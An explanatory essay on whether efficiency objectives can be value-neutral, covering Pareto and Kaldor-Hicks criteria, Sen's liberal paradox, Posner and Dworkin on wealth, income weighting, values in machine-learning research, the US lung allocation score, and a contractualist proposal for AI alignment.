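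In Bennett's example, three large power plants generate as much electricity as ten small ones and cost 20% less to run. But three firms may be too few for real competition, so they can charge higher prices, and some customers will buy less power than they would in a competitive market. A government can keep the firms small and give up the savings, or let them grow and accept that customers will buy less power. It can also regulate the large firms' prices, but then they may cut costs in ways that customers dislike. Shareholders, customers and plant workers will prefer different options, even if all of them are Pareto efficient.

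The blog *Taking and Trading (2010)*, summarising an essay by Heath, mentions enclosure as a case where sharing risk conflicts with trade. Enclosure turned common land into private farms. Owners could then sell or improve the land, but a labourer who lost his wages could no longer fall back on grazing a cow there.

Bennett thinks that Pareto improvements are rare in public policy, because even a plainly inefficient arrangement usually benefits someone. A government could instead aim to maximise total welfare, which in theory would let it rank every policy. But in practice people disagree about what policies will do, and even honest people tend to overestimate the general benefits of a policy that suits them. He concludes that a society needs a legislature to choose among efficient arrangements, and to choose again when technology changes, as when cars replaced railways. He is arguing against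 classical liberals who want constitutions to protect markets from politics, but his argument also applies to Heath's officials, since a regulator who lets the power firms merge has favoured one group over another.

Heath has a possible reply in his remarks on art galleries and national parks. Each pleases a minority, he says, but the state caters to so many minority tastes that everyone is likely to benefit at some point. The regulator might similarly say that people who lose from one decision will gain from the next. This is a reasonable hope where different people lose each time, but much less reasonable in Harbour if deaths are always cheaper to avert in Hill, because a government that maximises the total will then favour Hill every year.

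### Harm and liberty

Heath also applies the Pareto principle to business, arguing that managers may pursue profit as long as they don't exploit market failures. Endörfer and Larue object that people can be seriously harmed even in a perfect market. In their example, Ann grows red apples and Bob grows a new blue variety. Red apples go out of fashion, their price collapses, and Ann, who has no savings, starves. Nobody has cheated or polluted. The situations before and after the collapse are both Pareto efficient, so a manager who cared only about efficiency would have no reason to regret the change.

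Heath answers that the gains from competition as a whole outweigh such harms. Endörfer and Larue reply that this particular change produced no gain to offset Ann's death, since consumers in their example are no better off. This reply doesn't seem to fully answer Heath, who is defending a general practice of letting prices move. A government that froze prices whenever a producer might suffer would also block many changes that benefit consumers. But the gains from the practice go to other people, and they don't make it good for Ann.

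Another answer uses a theorem of welfare economics. Under ideal conditions, a competitive market can produce any Pareto efficient distribution if the government first divides up the assets suitably. The government could therefore tax Bob to keep Ann alive. Endörfer and Larue point out that Bob may lose more from the tax than he gained from the market, and then he has no self-interested reason to accept the arrangement.

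Heath can give a better answer using his theory of insurance. Perhaps neither grower knew, before the fashion changed, whose apples would lose their value. Both would then have had reason to join a scheme that supports growers who fail. But if Bob already knew he was safe, he was in the same position as the healthy resident with her £2,750 premium.

Endörfer and Larue also challenge the idea that every voluntary exchange is a Pareto improvement. A builder who buys a large stock of timber may raise its price for the next carpenter, and almost every sale has some similar effect. Endörfer and Larue would keep mutual benefit as the aim of market exchange but add two moral constraints, against discrimination and against exploiting market failures that foreseeably cause serious harm. Most people could accept both constraints, but for reasons that go beyond efficiency.

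The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raises a different objection in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He begins with choices that society should leave to the individual, such as the colour of her walls or whether she sleeps on her back, however many neighbours object. He requires only that at least two people each have the final say over at least one such choice. He then proves that no rule for ranking outcomes can respect both this liberty and the Pareto principle for every possible set of individual preferences.

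Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) sets out the standard example, in which Lewd and Prude have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to have to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it.

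Given a choice between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, Lewd would read it and Prude would not. Respecting each man's liberty to make that choice means ranking "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads", and "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the Pareto principle requires that ranking too. The three rankings form a circle, so whichever outcome a planner chooses, another ranks above it.

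In a reply to two critics, Sen said that the Pareto principle, liberalism and an unrestricted range of preferences can't all hold together. One response is to ignore preferences about other people's private choices. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* also finds a version of the paradox in Philip Pettit's account of freedom, and argues that restricting preferences doesn't easily avoid it there. Another response is to let Lewd and Prude sign a contract under which Prude reads the book. That respects their right to make agreements, but once Prude has the book he would rather throw it away, so somebody would have to watch him read it. The debate was still going in 1996, when Sen replied to the economists Buchanan and Mueller, as *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023) recounts.

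Heath can answer Sen more easily than a pure Paretian can, because he treats liberty as a separate principle and lets rights limit cost-benefit analysis. His officials could let Lewd read the book even though both men would prefer Prude to read it. They would override a unanimous preference for the sake of liberty, and would have to defend that to people who value liberty less.

### How much the neutral core contains

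Despite these objections, almost anyone can accept part of the Pareto principle. If everyone really would be better off under Y than under Z, it is hard to justify choosing Z. A public body does valuable work when it finds such cases or ends a stalemate that every side would give something up to escape.

How many plans the Pareto principle can eliminate depends heavily on the number of parties it has to satisfy. Suppose each district independently ranks 100 plans in a random order. With two districts, one plan has a one-in-four chance of beating another in both, and the principle eliminates about 95 of the 100 plans on average. With ten districts, the chance that one plan beats another in all of them falls to one in 1,024, and more than 90 plans survive on average.

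Real plans aren't random. Officials can reject more of them when corruption or bad engineering makes a plan worse for everyone, but fewer when a fixed budget makes one district's gain another's loss, as it often does. A national health service has millions of patients rather than ten districts, so the Pareto principle will usually leave its managers with many plans, and they will need some other standard to choose among them.

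## The view that efficiency standards always carry values

The Pareto principle needs a baseline, and a government that applies it normally uses what people own today. Critics of the idea that efficiency is neutral think this choice is already a value judgement. They think value judgements are also built into the word "efficient" itself and into the calculations officials do when a policy leaves some people worse off.

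### The distribution people start with

Suppose a landowner has 1,000 acres and leaves 400 of them idle, keeping them only because he likes owning a large estate. Twenty landless families nearby could feed themselves from those 400 acres but have nothing to offer in exchange. Giving them the land would make him slightly worse off, so it isn't a Pareto improvement, and the present arrangement can be Pareto efficient however hungry the families are. Van Staveren uses a similar landowner to argue that the Pareto criterion contains a strict no-harm rule against redistribution, under which no benefit to others can make up for even a small loss to one person. She regards this as a libertarian moral position.

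She also argues that the criterion doesn't reliably prevent waste in the everyday sense, because it measures how far people satisfy their desires, not how much they use up in doing so. The landowner's pleasure in his idle land counts as a benefit, just as a harvest would.

Defenders of markets usually stress that exchange is voluntary and so benefits both sides. Van Staveren replies that a sale is voluntary only if the seller could have refused it. A farmer who sells her last cow in a drought to buy flour is better off than if she had starved, but next year she will have no milk. She would have needed savings, welfare payments or common land to refuse the sale.

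Van Staveren also rejects the claim that redistribution must reduce output. *Efficiency* cites research on African farming households in which moving land, labour and fertiliser from men's cash crops to women's food crops raised total output by 10 to 40 per cent. This is useful evidence against that claim, but weaker evidence against the Pareto criterion. A household that grows 10 per cent more could compensate the men from the extra crop, which would make the change a Pareto improvement that the household had missed.

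Many economists would also say that van Staveren mistakes a criterion that doesn't assess distribution for one that bans redistribution. This is a good defence of an economist who is only describing who owns the land. But an official who may make only Pareto improvements will leave the land with its current owners, so for her the criterion does work as a ban.

Van Staveren's preferred alternative comes from Margaret Reid, an American home economist who in 1934 defined efficiency as the minimisation of waste. Reid's examples of waste included land left idle while farmers had none, tobacco grown in place of food, and luxury for the rich while the poor lacked necessities. Van Staveren admits that this standard isn't value-neutral either, and she is right, because counting a tobacco field as waste involves a judgement about smoking.

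### Whether "efficient" is a word like "cruel"

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (2004) raised a more general objection in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy*. He argued that many ordinary words describe and evaluate at the same time, and that nobody can separate the two parts. Philosophers say these words express *thick* concepts.

His main example is the word "cruel". A parent who hears that her child's teacher is very cruel doesn't need anyone to add that he is a bad teacher. Yet a historian can write that a king's cruelties provoked a rebellion and mean it as a plain statement of cause.

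The moral philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that a word like "cruel" could be split into a description, such as "causes deep suffering", and a judgment that this is wrong. Scientists could then keep the description and leave the judgment to others. Putnam replied that nobody can state the descriptive part without using "cruel" or a synonym. Surgeons who operated before anaesthetics caused terrible pain, but they weren't normally cruel. Someone who leads a gifted young person into debauchery to ruin her talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. People can apply the word to new cases only if they can imagine the point of view from which cruelty is bad.

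"Pareto efficient" isn't thick in this sense. Anyone can define it exactly without using the word "efficient", and can apply it to an arrangement they detest. According to Mongin's *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, economists usually define the term by what individuals prefer, which is a fact about those individuals, and then add a separate judgment that a Pareto-superior state is better. Mongin thinks value judgments in economics are often much harder to find and separate than this one.

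Putnam objected to the judgment added to the Pareto criterion. If economists favour the criterion because they think each person's satisfaction matters equally, they are relying on a moral belief. He pointed out that the defeat of Nazi Germany wasn't a Pareto improvement, since it left Hitler worse off.

"Wasteful" is like "cruel" in that describing something with the word also judges it. In *With the Efficiency Trope Exposed as a Fraud*, Buchanan argues that "wasteful" means that something isn't worth what it uses. This differs from the natural analysis, which splits the meaning into a factual claim that a procedure uses more than would suffice and a judgement that this is bad. Buchanan's example is an office that makes people apply in two steps when one would seem to suffice. The second step catches no errors, but it may be a solemn ceremony that applicants value, or it may keep the clerk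 who performs it out of poverty. Two people can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the step is wasteful.

Buchanan says the same of the US military academies, which cost far more per officer than other training schools. Their defenders cite tradition and morale. He isn't persuaded, but he accepts that this reflects his own values and that calling the defenders "in favor of waste" wouldn't prove him right.

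Buchanan goes too far when he concludes that claims about efficiency are only disguised moral choices. If an official defends the second step by saying it catches fraud, and it has caught none in ten years, his defence is factually wrong. And when a water main leaks into the sea, everyone can agree without debate that it is wasteful.

*Economics is Thick* (McCain, 2017) explains that philosophers still dispute whether thick terms can be split into a description and a value judgment. Either answer is a problem for the proposal for a neutral objective. If "waste" can't be split, an instruction to minimise it contains a value judgment. If it can, somebody has to supply the judgment separately, by deciding which uses of a resource are worthwhile.

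### Counting what people would pay

Nearly every policy has losers, so most practical claims about efficiency depend on the Kaldor-Hicks test, which officials usually apply by asking how much people would pay. *Efficiency Is Sacred*, by the economist Robin Hanson, gives a clever defence of this method. An analyst is supposed to count every effect of a policy and everything people care about, so the total already includes every trade-off. If people care about birdsong or fairness to strangers, they will pay something for it, and that amount will be included in the total.

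But the sum still favours people who can offer more, as it did in the two villages with the grocery van, and the result can be much worse than a long walk home. Suppose a ferry to a small island has one refrigerated box left before a storm. A rich household would pay £1,000 to have oysters for a party. A poor household would pay £100, which is all it has, to bring over the insulin its daughter needs to survive the week. Measured by willingness to pay, the oysters are worth £900 more than the insulin. Nobody on the ferry thinks the party matters more, but the rich household can offer more because £1,000 is a small part of its wealth.

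The result can change if the poor household already has a ticket for the box. The analyst then asks how much the household would accept to give the ticket up, and the parents would refuse £1,000 or any other sum. The rich household could not compensate them, so moving the box to the oysters would fail the test. The only difference between the two cases is who held the ticket at the start. If nobody held it, an analyst has to choose between asking what people would pay and asking what they would accept. Analysts often prefer to ask what people would pay, partly because a person's income limits her answer, but that question also gives the rich the larger advantage.

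If the rich household really handed over £500 and the parents could buy insulin from another boat, both households might be content. But van Staveren doubts that winners would pay enough, because losers tend to have less bargaining power. She adds that some losses, such as a death, can't be compensated, and that some things have no sensible price. Few people could say how much money they would want to change their religion.

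### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that the test can rank each of two situations above the other, a problem that would remain even if everyone were equally rich.

Iris and Joel live off one plantation. In State 1 it grows mostly tea, which Joel loves, but Iris owns nearly all of it. In State 2 it grows mostly coffee, which Iris loves, but Joel owns nearly all of it. The figures show how well off each person is on their own scale, so 21 is better than 20 for Iris, but adding her figure to Joel's would be meaningless.

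| | As things stand (Iris, Joel) | After sharing out the crop differently (Iris, Joel) |
|---|---|---|
| State 1: tea | (20, 10) | (11, 21) |
| State 2: coffee | (10, 20) | (21, 11) |

Suppose the plantation grows tea, which leaves Iris and Joel at (20, 10), and an official asks whether to switch to coffee. Switching would move them to (10, 20), but Joel could then give Iris enough coffee to bring them to (21, 11). Both would be better off than they were with tea, so the switch passes the test. The plantation switches, but Joel keeps the coffee, and they stay at (10, 20).

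Next year the official asks whether to go back to tea. Iris could then give Joel enough tea to bring them to (11, 21), where both would be better off than at (10, 20), so this change passes too. If she keeps the tea, they are back at (20, 10), and the first change would pass again.

The reversal is possible because the test compares what people have now with what they could have after a switch and a transfer, but not with what they could have if the present crop were shared out differently. Each crop is better suited to the person who owns little of it, so whichever crop they aren't growing looks better.

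Scitovsky proposed that a change should pass only if the change back would fail. Under this stricter rule, neither tea nor coffee ranks above the other, and the official needs another reason to choose. But the economist W. M. Gorman showed in 1955 that the rule can still produce contradictions by ranking three or more states in a circle.

For a small project such as a new bus shelter, a reversal is unlikely, because the project hardly alters what people own or what things cost. Reversals are a more serious worry for land reform or a new trade policy. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the problem in the ferry example matters more, because differences in wealth affect small decisions as well as large ones.

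### Whether wealth is worth maximising

The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner accepted that the method favours people with money and defended it anyway. In *Utilitarianism, Economics, and Legal Theory* (1979), he argued that judges should aim to maximise wealth, meaning the total value of everything in society, measured by what people would pay for it or would demand before giving it up. Under this measure, a desire counts only if the person has money or property to back it.

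Posner thought maximising wealth was better than maximising happiness. A utilitarian has to worry about a sadist whose pleasure exceeds his victims' pain. Under Posner's principle, the sadist would have to buy his victims' consent, which few people could afford for long. The principle also rewards hard work and keeping promises, because people usually have to make things that others want to become rich in a market. But Posner accepted the harsh consequence that a person who can't produce as much as she consumes, through no fault of her own, has no claim to support unless someone is willing to pay for it.

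The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980), asking whether a society is better in any way just because it has more wealth in Posner's sense. In his example, Derek owns a book that he would sell for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, who pays nothing. Wealth has gone up by $1, since the book now belongs to the person who would pay more for it. Dworkin saw no way in which this was an improvement.

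Dworkin then changed the story to rule out the possibility that Amartya simply enjoys the book more. Derek is now poor and ill, and the book is one of his few comforts. He would sell it for $2 only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would spend $3 on the small chance that he might read it one day. The tyrant's transfer still adds $1 to society's wealth, although it makes Derek miserable and does almost nothing for Amartya.

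Dworkin was asking whether the extra dollar is good in itself. If wealth is good only because it tends to bring health or happiness, those are the real goals, and we have to check in each case whether more wealth brings more of them, which it doesn't for Derek. A defender can say the example is unfair, because two people with one book can bargain without a tyrant, and Posner mostly wanted judges to step in where bargaining was too expensive. That makes the tyrant less relevant to real courts, but it doesn't show that wealth is good in itself.

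Posner also appealed to consent. A person who buys a lottery ticket and loses has no complaint, because she agreed to the risk. Similarly, he argued, drivers would agree in advance to whichever accident law costs least overall, because it would keep their insurance cheap, even though some will later lose cases they would have won under another law. Dworkin objected that people haven't agreed to something just because they would have. If I would have sold you my bicycle for £50 yesterday, that doesn't entitle you to take it today and leave me £50.

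Hicks had a more practical version of this defence. Like Heath on galleries and parks, he expected losses to even out. In 1941 he suggested that if a community applied the test consistently, almost everyone would probably be better off after enough time. Simple arithmetic can support this. If each of 100 unrelated policies is equally likely to gain a household £3 or cost it £2, the household can expect to end up £50 ahead, with only about a 2 per cent chance of losing money overall.

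But if officials measure benefits by willingness to pay, a poor household will lose more often because its offers are low. In this example it needs to win 40 times out of 100 to break even, and winning only 35 times leaves it £25 behind. The defence also fails for losses that people can't recover from, since the daughter on the island won't benefit from next year's cheaper bus fares if she dies this week.

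### Weighting a poor household's pound

Giving extra weight to poorer people, as Heath allows, is a standard remedy among economists. An extra £100 matters more to a cleaner than to a surgeon, and the *elasticity of marginal utility* measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises. If one household's income is ten times another's and the elasticity is *e*, each pound to the poorer household counts 10<sup>*e*</sup> times as much as a pound to the richer one.

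In the ferry example, the rich household offers £1,000 and the poor household offers £100. If the rich household's income is ten times the poor household's, the value of the poor household's £100 depends heavily on the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Weight on the poor household's pound | Weighted value of its £100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | £100 |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | £631 |
| 1 | 10 | £1,000 |
| 1.4 | 25.1 | £2,512 |

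The oysters rank higher at 0.8, the insulin ranks higher at 1.4, and they tie at 1. The top row is the ordinary unweighted method, which still gives everybody a weight of one. It can seem neutral because the analyst doesn't adjust anything.

Economists can partly estimate the elasticity from behaviour, such as how much people pay to insure themselves against losing income, but this doesn't make the weights purely factual. The estimates show how much one person values money at different levels of her own income. Using them to compare two people requires assuming that both get the same benefit from the same income, and Robbins wanted to keep that kind of comparison out of economic science.

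The United States briefly adopted this remedy as an official option. Circular A-4 is the federal guidance on how agencies should analyse the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version asked agencies to describe separately who would gain and who would lose. In November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that issues the Circular, replaced it with a new version. This added further options, including weights based on the marginal utility of income, as *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) explains. It suggested an elasticity of 1.4 for these weights.

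According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new rules applied to proposed regulations from 1 March 2024 and to other final regulations from 1 January 2025. The Office withdrew them in February 2025, a month after a new administration took office, and reinstated the 2003 version. The change is hard to explain as a correction of fact, because the benefit American households got from an extra dollar still depended on their income.

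Some economists make a respectable case against using weights. They think regulators should produce the largest total and leave redistribution to taxes and benefits, which can help the poor at a lower cost. On the island, giving the family enough money to outbid the party would be a good solution if the government did it before the ferry left. If it didn't, the regulator couldn't defend the unweighted result on the grounds that the government could have paid.

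### What machine-learning papers mean by efficiency

The critics' view also has some empirical support from computer science, where "efficient" sounds most like a purely technical word. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examines 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The papers date from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, so the study is now mainly a historical record. Six researchers read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences by hand with the qualities each presented as desirable.

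Performance appeared as a value in 96 per cent of the papers and efficiency in 84 per cent. No paper mentioned justice or autonomy. About two-thirds did not mention any need in society, and only two papers mentioned possible bad effects of the work.

An efficient model uses less of something, such as data, memory, electricity or time. But Birhane and colleagues found that, of the papers that valued efficiency, only 15 per cent valued needing few resources. The papers more commonly praised efficiency because it let researchers build larger models or use more data. None of them offered evidence that efficiency could help people with little computing power or reduce carbon emissions. If a new method halves the memory that a model needs, a laboratory can run the same model on cheaper machines or a model twice as large on its existing machines. Both count as gains in efficiency.

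Birhane and colleagues make a similar point about accuracy. The papers usually measured it as an average that weighted every example equally. Suppose 90 per cent of the photographs in a test show one group of people. A system that identifies 99 per cent of those correctly, but only 59 per cent of the photographs of everyone else, still has an overall accuracy of 95 per cent. Weighting each photograph equally gives the smaller group very little influence on the result, much as weighting each pound equally gives a poor household very little influence.

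The researchers go further and conclude that the field's leading values tend to concentrate power in large companies and elite universities. The evidence for this is weaker because they studied what authors wrote, and a method praised for scaling up may also have helped a student with one old computer. They chose famous papers deliberately, so the percentages don't describe the whole field. Labelling values also takes judgment. Pairs of researchers agreed on 87 per cent of their sentence labels, but their agreement about which values each paper contained was only moderate on a stricter measure that allows for chance (0.45, where 1 is perfect).

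There doesn't seem to be a direct replication, but Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand to build and test word-based classifiers for ten values. Efficiency was prominent in research on computer architecture and operating systems. Interdisciplinary fields, such as the ethics of computing and the study of how people use computers, were less likely to mention it than traditional fields.

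This supports the modest claim that efficiency is one value among several, and that research communities differ in how much attention they give it. It can't confirm the finding about scaling up, because the classifiers detect whether a sentence values efficiency but don't record what the saved resources are for. Birhane and colleagues also tried automatic labelling and found that it tended to detect values that are easy to spot and miss those that authors express more subtly.

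## Openly chosen objectives in place of neutral ones

If every efficiency standard reflects values, whoever writes an objective can at least state those values and let others challenge them. Supporters of this fourth position claim that the resulting objective can be legitimate without being neutral, so that people who would have chosen differently still have good reason to accept it.

The American political scientist Alfred de Grazia, in *The Science and Values of Administration II* (1961), argued that all practical advice has the form "To get A, do X". Advice to keep reports in loose-leaf folders helps only an office that wants to keep its reports and expects to add to them. The advice seems objective until one clerk thinks the reports should be thrown away. De Grazia concluded that an applied science can be neutral only by making its goals explicit and giving them fixed weights. This is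 a very weak kind of neutrality, since an official could meet the standard by announcing that a death in the capital counts twice as much as a death in the provinces and then applying that weighting consistently.

Even stating a goal can be hard. De Grazia reproduces a 1952 army order that defines "smoking in bed", apparently because soldiers had found loopholes in the ban. A man with both feet on the floor was using the bed as a chair, so he wasn't in it. De Grazia thought that rules stay short while everyone shares the goal and become complicated once people disagree.

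He also listed several ways to get the values: survey people, start from what an organisation's sponsors accept as right, infer them from what officials already do, or use one's own. Science alone can't show which of these to use, so the choice needs another kind of defence.

### Conditions for a fair rationing decision

The best-known defence comes from health care. In the 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked how American health insurers could legitimately refuse to pay for some treatments. Reasonable people disagree about whether to spend money on a small chance of saving one dying patient or on new hips for twenty others, and the principles they share are too vague to settle the disagreement. Daniels and Sabin thought people could still accept the decision as fair if it met four conditions, which they called *accountability for reasonableness*.

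The *publicity* condition requires decision-makers to publish their decisions and the reasons for them. To meet it, an allocating system would need public weights and a published reason for the size of each. Publishing the software wouldn't be enough if nobody could tell a patient why she ranked below someone else.

The *relevance* condition requires reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting varied needs with limited resources. A patient who lives far from a donor can see why a long flight counts against her, even if she thinks it should count for less, but she has no reason to accept a bonus for patients whose relatives gave money to the hospital. The condition also restricts systems that learn from data. Suppose patients from one postcode die sooner after surgery because their local clinic is bad. A system that used postcodes to predict survival might be more accurate,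 but it would give those patients fewer organs because they already had worse care.

The *appeals* condition gives people a way to challenge a decision and requires decision-makers to revise their rules when better evidence or arguments appear. Running the same formula again would give the same answer, so an allocating system needs someone with the authority to overrule it. Finally, *enforcement* means somebody makes sure the decision-maker meets the other three conditions. For an allocating system, that would be an outside body that can see what the system recommended, check who got the resource, and stop the system if necessary.

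### The American score for donor lungs

The United States ranks patients for donor lungs with a score that meets many of these conditions. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, approved the score in December 2021, and it took effect on March 9, 2023. The earlier rules sorted patients into groups, such as those with the donor's blood type within 250 nautical miles, and then ranked patients within each group. OPTN (2021) replaced these hard boundaries with a single score built from five goals: urgency, survival after a transplant, help for people with biological disadvantages, access for certain groups, and efficiency.

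Each time a lung becomes available, every suitable patient gets a score out of 100, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score*, updated in May 2026, divides the five goals into eight components. The table gives their weights to two decimal places.

| Component | Patients who gain most | Earlier weight | Weight since May 2026 |
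|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | Those likely to die soon without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant survival | Those likely to live longest in the five years after one | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type | Those whose blood type suits fewest donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Sensitisation | Those whose antibodies rule out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | Those whose size rules out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
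| Child status | Those who joined the list before turning 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Prior living donation | Those who once donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency | Those whose hospital is near the donor's | 10 | 15 |

"Placement efficiency" here means the lower cost and trouble of moving a lung a short distance. A system that maximised it alone would send each lung to the nearest hospital with a suitable patient. The other 85 points cover factors that such a system would leave out. For instance, a patient with type O blood can take lungs from only about half of donors, while a patient with type AB can take them from all. Extra points for type O compensate for that bad luck, whether or not they lead to more transplants.

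The guide says that either data analysis or value judgements determine how each component turns a patient's circumstances into points. Every extra day of survival after a transplant earns the same number of points, but the urgency component follows a steep curve. A patient expected to live 247 of the next 365 days without a transplant gets under 8 per cent of the available points, while one with only a few days left gets nearly all of them. Data can help estimate how long each patient will live, but treating a day as more important for someone close to death is a value judgement.

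To find weights, the network asked people to compare the aims in pairs. OPTN (2020) reports that access for children came first in the average ranking and placement efficiency came last, although the weights varied between groups of respondents. According to Valapour and colleagues, several rounds of such analysis led to weights of 15 per cent for biology and 20 per cent for patient access. The network's lung committee wanted further analysis of how different weights on urgency, survival and efficiency would affect patients. The score it finally adopted gave patient access 25 per cent, so the survey results influenced the weights but did not determine them.

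*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports that early studies found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list under the new score. The network also corrected at least one problem quickly. Neeraj Sinha, who works for one of its member institutions, writes in a public comment that transplant rates for patients with type O blood fell after the score was introduced, and that the network adjusted those patients' points in September 2023.

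### How efficiency gained five points

In 2024 the agencies that offer organs to hospitals placed about 15 per cent of lungs out of sequence, skipping patients who ranked higher. One committee member pointed out that working through the first 20 places on a list could take at least 11 hours. In October 2025 the federal agency that oversees the network reported that the practice had become more common since the score was introduced, and the network's board asked the lung committee for changes that would make lungs easier to place.

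The committee reviewed simulations on 17 November and favoured an option that raised the weight on efficiency to 15 per cent and made points fall faster with distance. Lungs were predicted to travel about 100 nautical miles less, and the first 25 places on a typical list would involve 14 hospitals instead of 16 (OPTN, 2025). Deaths on the waiting list might rise slightly, though the change was within the margin of error. The shortest patients, who already get fewer transplants and are disproportionately women, might get slightly fewer still.

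Twelve members recommended leaving the score unchanged while they watched the figures, which were already improving. When the vice chair asked which change they would pick if the board insisted on one, nine chose the 15 per cent option and three abstained. Three days later the board adopted that option by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025). The board used an emergency procedure that put public comment after the decision.

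The weight on efficiency rose by half, but the new distance scale can increase the penalty for distance by far more. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) prints the old and new formulas. Under the old ones, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.3 points fewer than a patient 400 miles away. She now gets 9 fewer. Suppose the two patients differ only in distance and urgency, and the nearer one can expect to survive the whole of the next year without a transplant. The distant patient used to rank higher if she could expect to live for less than about 275 days of that year. Now the threshold is about 102 days. An advantage of publishing the formulas is that readers can calculate this change, which the headline weights don't show.

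The board took the five points from all the other components in proportion, which was one choice among many, even if it sounds even-handed. In the comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Sinha asks the board to reverse the change or, failing that, to take all five points from children. He says that no adult could overtake a child even then. That claim seems too strong, since an adult close to death can get more than 15 points for urgency alone. Two directors of a Florida lung programme worry about older patients with scarred lungs, who already lose points because they have fewer years to gain.

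The board's aim also had support from LifeLink of Florida, which recovers organs for transplant and told OPTN that it backed efforts to strengthen the integrity of allocation. The enforcement condition helps explain why. If staff often skip the list, the published weights don't describe who gets lungs, and a cruder formula may be fairer if people follow it. But according to the board's own summary, out-of-sequence placement had already fallen close to its level before the score was introduced, so better enforcement of the existing rules might have been enough.

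The emergency procedure is harder to defend. ISHLT (2026), the international society for heart and lung transplant specialists, found too little evidence for either the change or the way the board adopted it. Sinha points out that the new weights took effect about six months after the vote, which suggests there was no emergency. Even if the network needed that time to prepare, it could have collected comments in the meantime. However, the change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it, so opponents have a second chance to persuade the board.

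### Asking the public about particular patients

The lung survey was about general aims, but Freedman and colleagues, in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), asked people to choose between imaginary patients. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own relatives are willing to donate but aren't compatible. A computer looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and several sets often tie.

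Freedman and colleagues first asked people which patient characteristics ought to matter in allocating kidneys. They then built eight patient profiles that differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (rare or heavy) and whether the patient had another serious health problem. For every pair of profiles, a second group chose which patient should get a kidney. A statistical model turned their choices into a weight for each profile, which the algorithm used to break ties.

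This was a cautious demonstration of a method, because a tie-breaker can't reduce the number of transplants in a round. But it meant that the researchers settled the largest value judgement before they asked anyone. Participants could say that a young patient should come before an old one, but not that one very urgent transplant should come before two less urgent ones.

Later work suggests that such answers are somewhat unstable. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler and colleagues asked the same people the same kidney questions in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult. A large survey can average out a lot of this wavering, but not a prejudice that most respondents share. The wavering is a bigger problem for a system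 that learns one person's values from a single sitting, and people most need help with the hard cases where they waver.

### Agreements that nobody has negotiated

Surveys and committees are slow, and an AI system may face thousands of small conflicts a day. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such systems approximate what the affected parties would agree to. Contractualism, the moral theory behind the proposal, is about finding terms that people with different values would accept in a fair negotiation. An ideal negotiation would need unlimited time and information, so the system has to choose a less demanding substitute that suits the case.

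An AI system that assigns office rooms can usually follow a rule, such as first come, first served. If a team with a visiting client wants a room that another team booked for a routine chat, the system might simulate the bargain the two teams would strike. If the company is about to give one team the only large room for a year, the system should probably bring the teams together to negotiate. Levine and colleagues also describe stored welfare weights, which a system can apply without new negotiations. The lung score is similar, because the network debates the weights in advance and a computer applies them when a donor appears.

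Levine and colleagues suggest a formula that measures the benefit of an arrangement by multiplying everyone's gains over what they would have had without cooperation. The system picks the method with the highest expected product after a deduction for the resources it uses. They offer this as one possible formalisation, and it brings back the problem of the baseline. Suppose two farmers could share a reservoir worth £100 a year. One already has a well worth £60 a year, which he would give up, and the other has no water. If each farmer's utility rises linearly with money, the product is largest when the first gets £80 and the second gets £20, because each then gains £20. Levine and colleagues rule out agreements based on deception, manipulation or coercion, but the first farmer gets four times as much without any of these.

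Subtracting a penalty for effort from the product of people's gains also makes the choice of procedure depend on the units used to measure utility. Suppose a simple rule gives two people gains of 4 and 4 with a penalty of 1, for a score of 15. A simulated negotiation gives them 5 and 4 with a penalty of 6, for a score of 14, so the system uses the rule. If we measure the first person's utility in units half as large, her gains become 8 under the rule and 10 under the negotiation. The rule now scores 31 and the negotiation 34, so the system switches to the negotiation, although nothing about either person has changed. Whoever sets the units therefore decides how much effort the system spends on getting an agreement right.

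Simulated agreement also isn't consent, for the reason Dworkin gave about the bicycle. A simulation can include only the interests and options its designers thought of. A model of lung patients might have predicted that many would oppose the new weights, but it might not have included Sinha's proposal to find the five points elsewhere. Levine and colleagues accept that real bargaining is especially important in new situations with many parties, and choosing an objective for a whole health service is surely one of those.

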